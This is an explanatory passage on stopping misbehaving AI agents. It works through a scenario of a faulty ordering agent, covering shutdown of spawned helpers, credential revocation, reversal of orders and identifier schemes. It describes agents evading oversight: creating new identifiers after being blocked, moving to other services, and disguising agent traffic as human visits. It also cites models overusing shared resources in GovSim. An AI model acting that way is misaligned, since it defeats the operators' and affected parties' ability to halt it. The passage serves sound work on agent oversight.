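At 9:15 a supplier notices the strange quantity and wants the agent to stop. An AI company runs the agent for the restaurant chain. The supplier has the chain's phone number, but the order also carries an identifier, which the supplier can use to reach people who can shut the agent down even if nobody at the chain answers.

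The AI company gets the message at 9:20. A single complaint might be an ordinary disagreement about an order, but soon other suppliers report helper agents whose records all list the same parent agent. Chan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which several services report one malfunctioning agent to the company that runs it. They note that the agent could still move on to new services if these ones blocked it, and that the company might not respond to the reports.

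At 9:40 the company shuts down the parent agent. If the shutdown doesn't extend to the ten helpers, all 200 suppliers will get another wrong order at 10:00. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down any agents it created, and that agents have a time limit in case this fails.

As a precaution, the company also revokes the credentials of all eleven agents. Suppose 120 suppliers check with the issuer before accepting each order, while the other 80 look only at the expiry date. If the credentials were issued at 9:00 and last 24 hours, a helper that is still running can place wrong orders with its share of those 80 until the next morning. If all ten helpers are still running, they can place 80 wrong orders an hour, or 1,840 by 8:00 a.m. If the credentials last 15 minutes instead, the last one expires by 9:55 and no supplier accepts an order at 10:00, but each agent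 has to renew its credential 96 times a day.

An identifier does not give anyone the right to cancel the 200 orders placed at 9:00. With a two-hour clearance period, the restaurant chain could cancel them all until 11:00, provided it has a complete list. Without a clearance period, suppliers who have already sent out the vegetables can insist on payment, and the chain has to negotiate with each of them.

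#### If the restaurant chain runs the agent itself

A company or person can also run an agent on their own computers. Most of the steps then depend on the owner.

| Step | Agent run by an AI company | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The company issues and signs it | Missing, or made by the owner |
| Contact | The company's staff on call | Only the owner, who may not answer |
| Shutdown | The company can do it | Only the owner can do it |
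| Revocation | The company stops renewing the credentials | Each supplier has to block the agent separately |
| Reversal | Under the contract with the restaurant chain | The same, if the supplier knows who the customer is |

An honest owner who answers the phone can stop a self-hosted agent as quickly as an AI company could. If the owner is asleep, the stop request goes unanswered, and 200 suppliers each have to notice the problem for themselves. If the owner is anonymous, nobody knows where to send the request. The agent can also create a new identifier whenever a supplier blocks the old one.

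When an agent's orders are paid by card, the bank that issued the card could also stop them by refusing payment. The bank can do this wherever the agent runs, so it could keep all 200 suppliers from being drawn in again without contacting any of them. It could not stop orders placed on account, which is how many restaurants buy their vegetables.

False reports are a risk in both cases. Someone could copy an agent's identifier to send spam, or invent complaints to get a competitor's agent shut down. Chan and colleagues advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. If the complaint were about a vegetable order, the AI company could pause the agent for a few minutes and check with the restaurant chain, which would do little harm if the complaint turned out to be false.

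### Operators who do not join

Safety measures take money and time, so operators that skip them have an advantage. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which groups of language models shared resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually used up the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. An operator that told its own agents to use less would leave more for the others. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared platform has to enforce such limits, but these would again not apply to agents that don't use the platform.

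A halt can work without covering every operator. In the branching model, a cascade with an R of 1.5 stops growing once the halt cuts more than a third of its links. If the operators who join control 60% of the links and their halt works on 80% of those, they cut 48% of all links and R falls to 0.78. If they control only 30%, they cut 24%, and the cascade keeps growing with an R of 1.14. The model assumes that agents do not switch to operators outside the scheme, which they might do if those operators are cheaper or never pause.

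Services can give people a reason to get identifiers for their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest imposing rate limits on agents without identifiers instead of blocking them. Encrypted websites became the norm in a similar way, after browsers began to warn people about unencrypted ones. Let's Encrypt also helped by issuing the necessary certificates automatically and for free. Nobody runs an equivalent service for agents, and without one, requiring identifiers would mostly hurt people who run their own agents.

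A service could also give agents a separate way to connect, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a harmful instruction started spreading, the service could close the channel and stay open to people. Higher rate limits would give agents a reason to use the channel. Agents in early 2025 had another reason, because they still struggled with websites built for people, but Chan and colleagues warned that this incentive might not last. OpenAI's agents wrote to DseWiki through requests that looked like ordinary page visits, so closing an agent channel would not have kept them out.

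Requirements are easier to enforce where agents need something that only a few organizations can provide. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to ask for identifiers when agents make large payments. This could reach even operators that never joined any scheme, because they would still need a bank.
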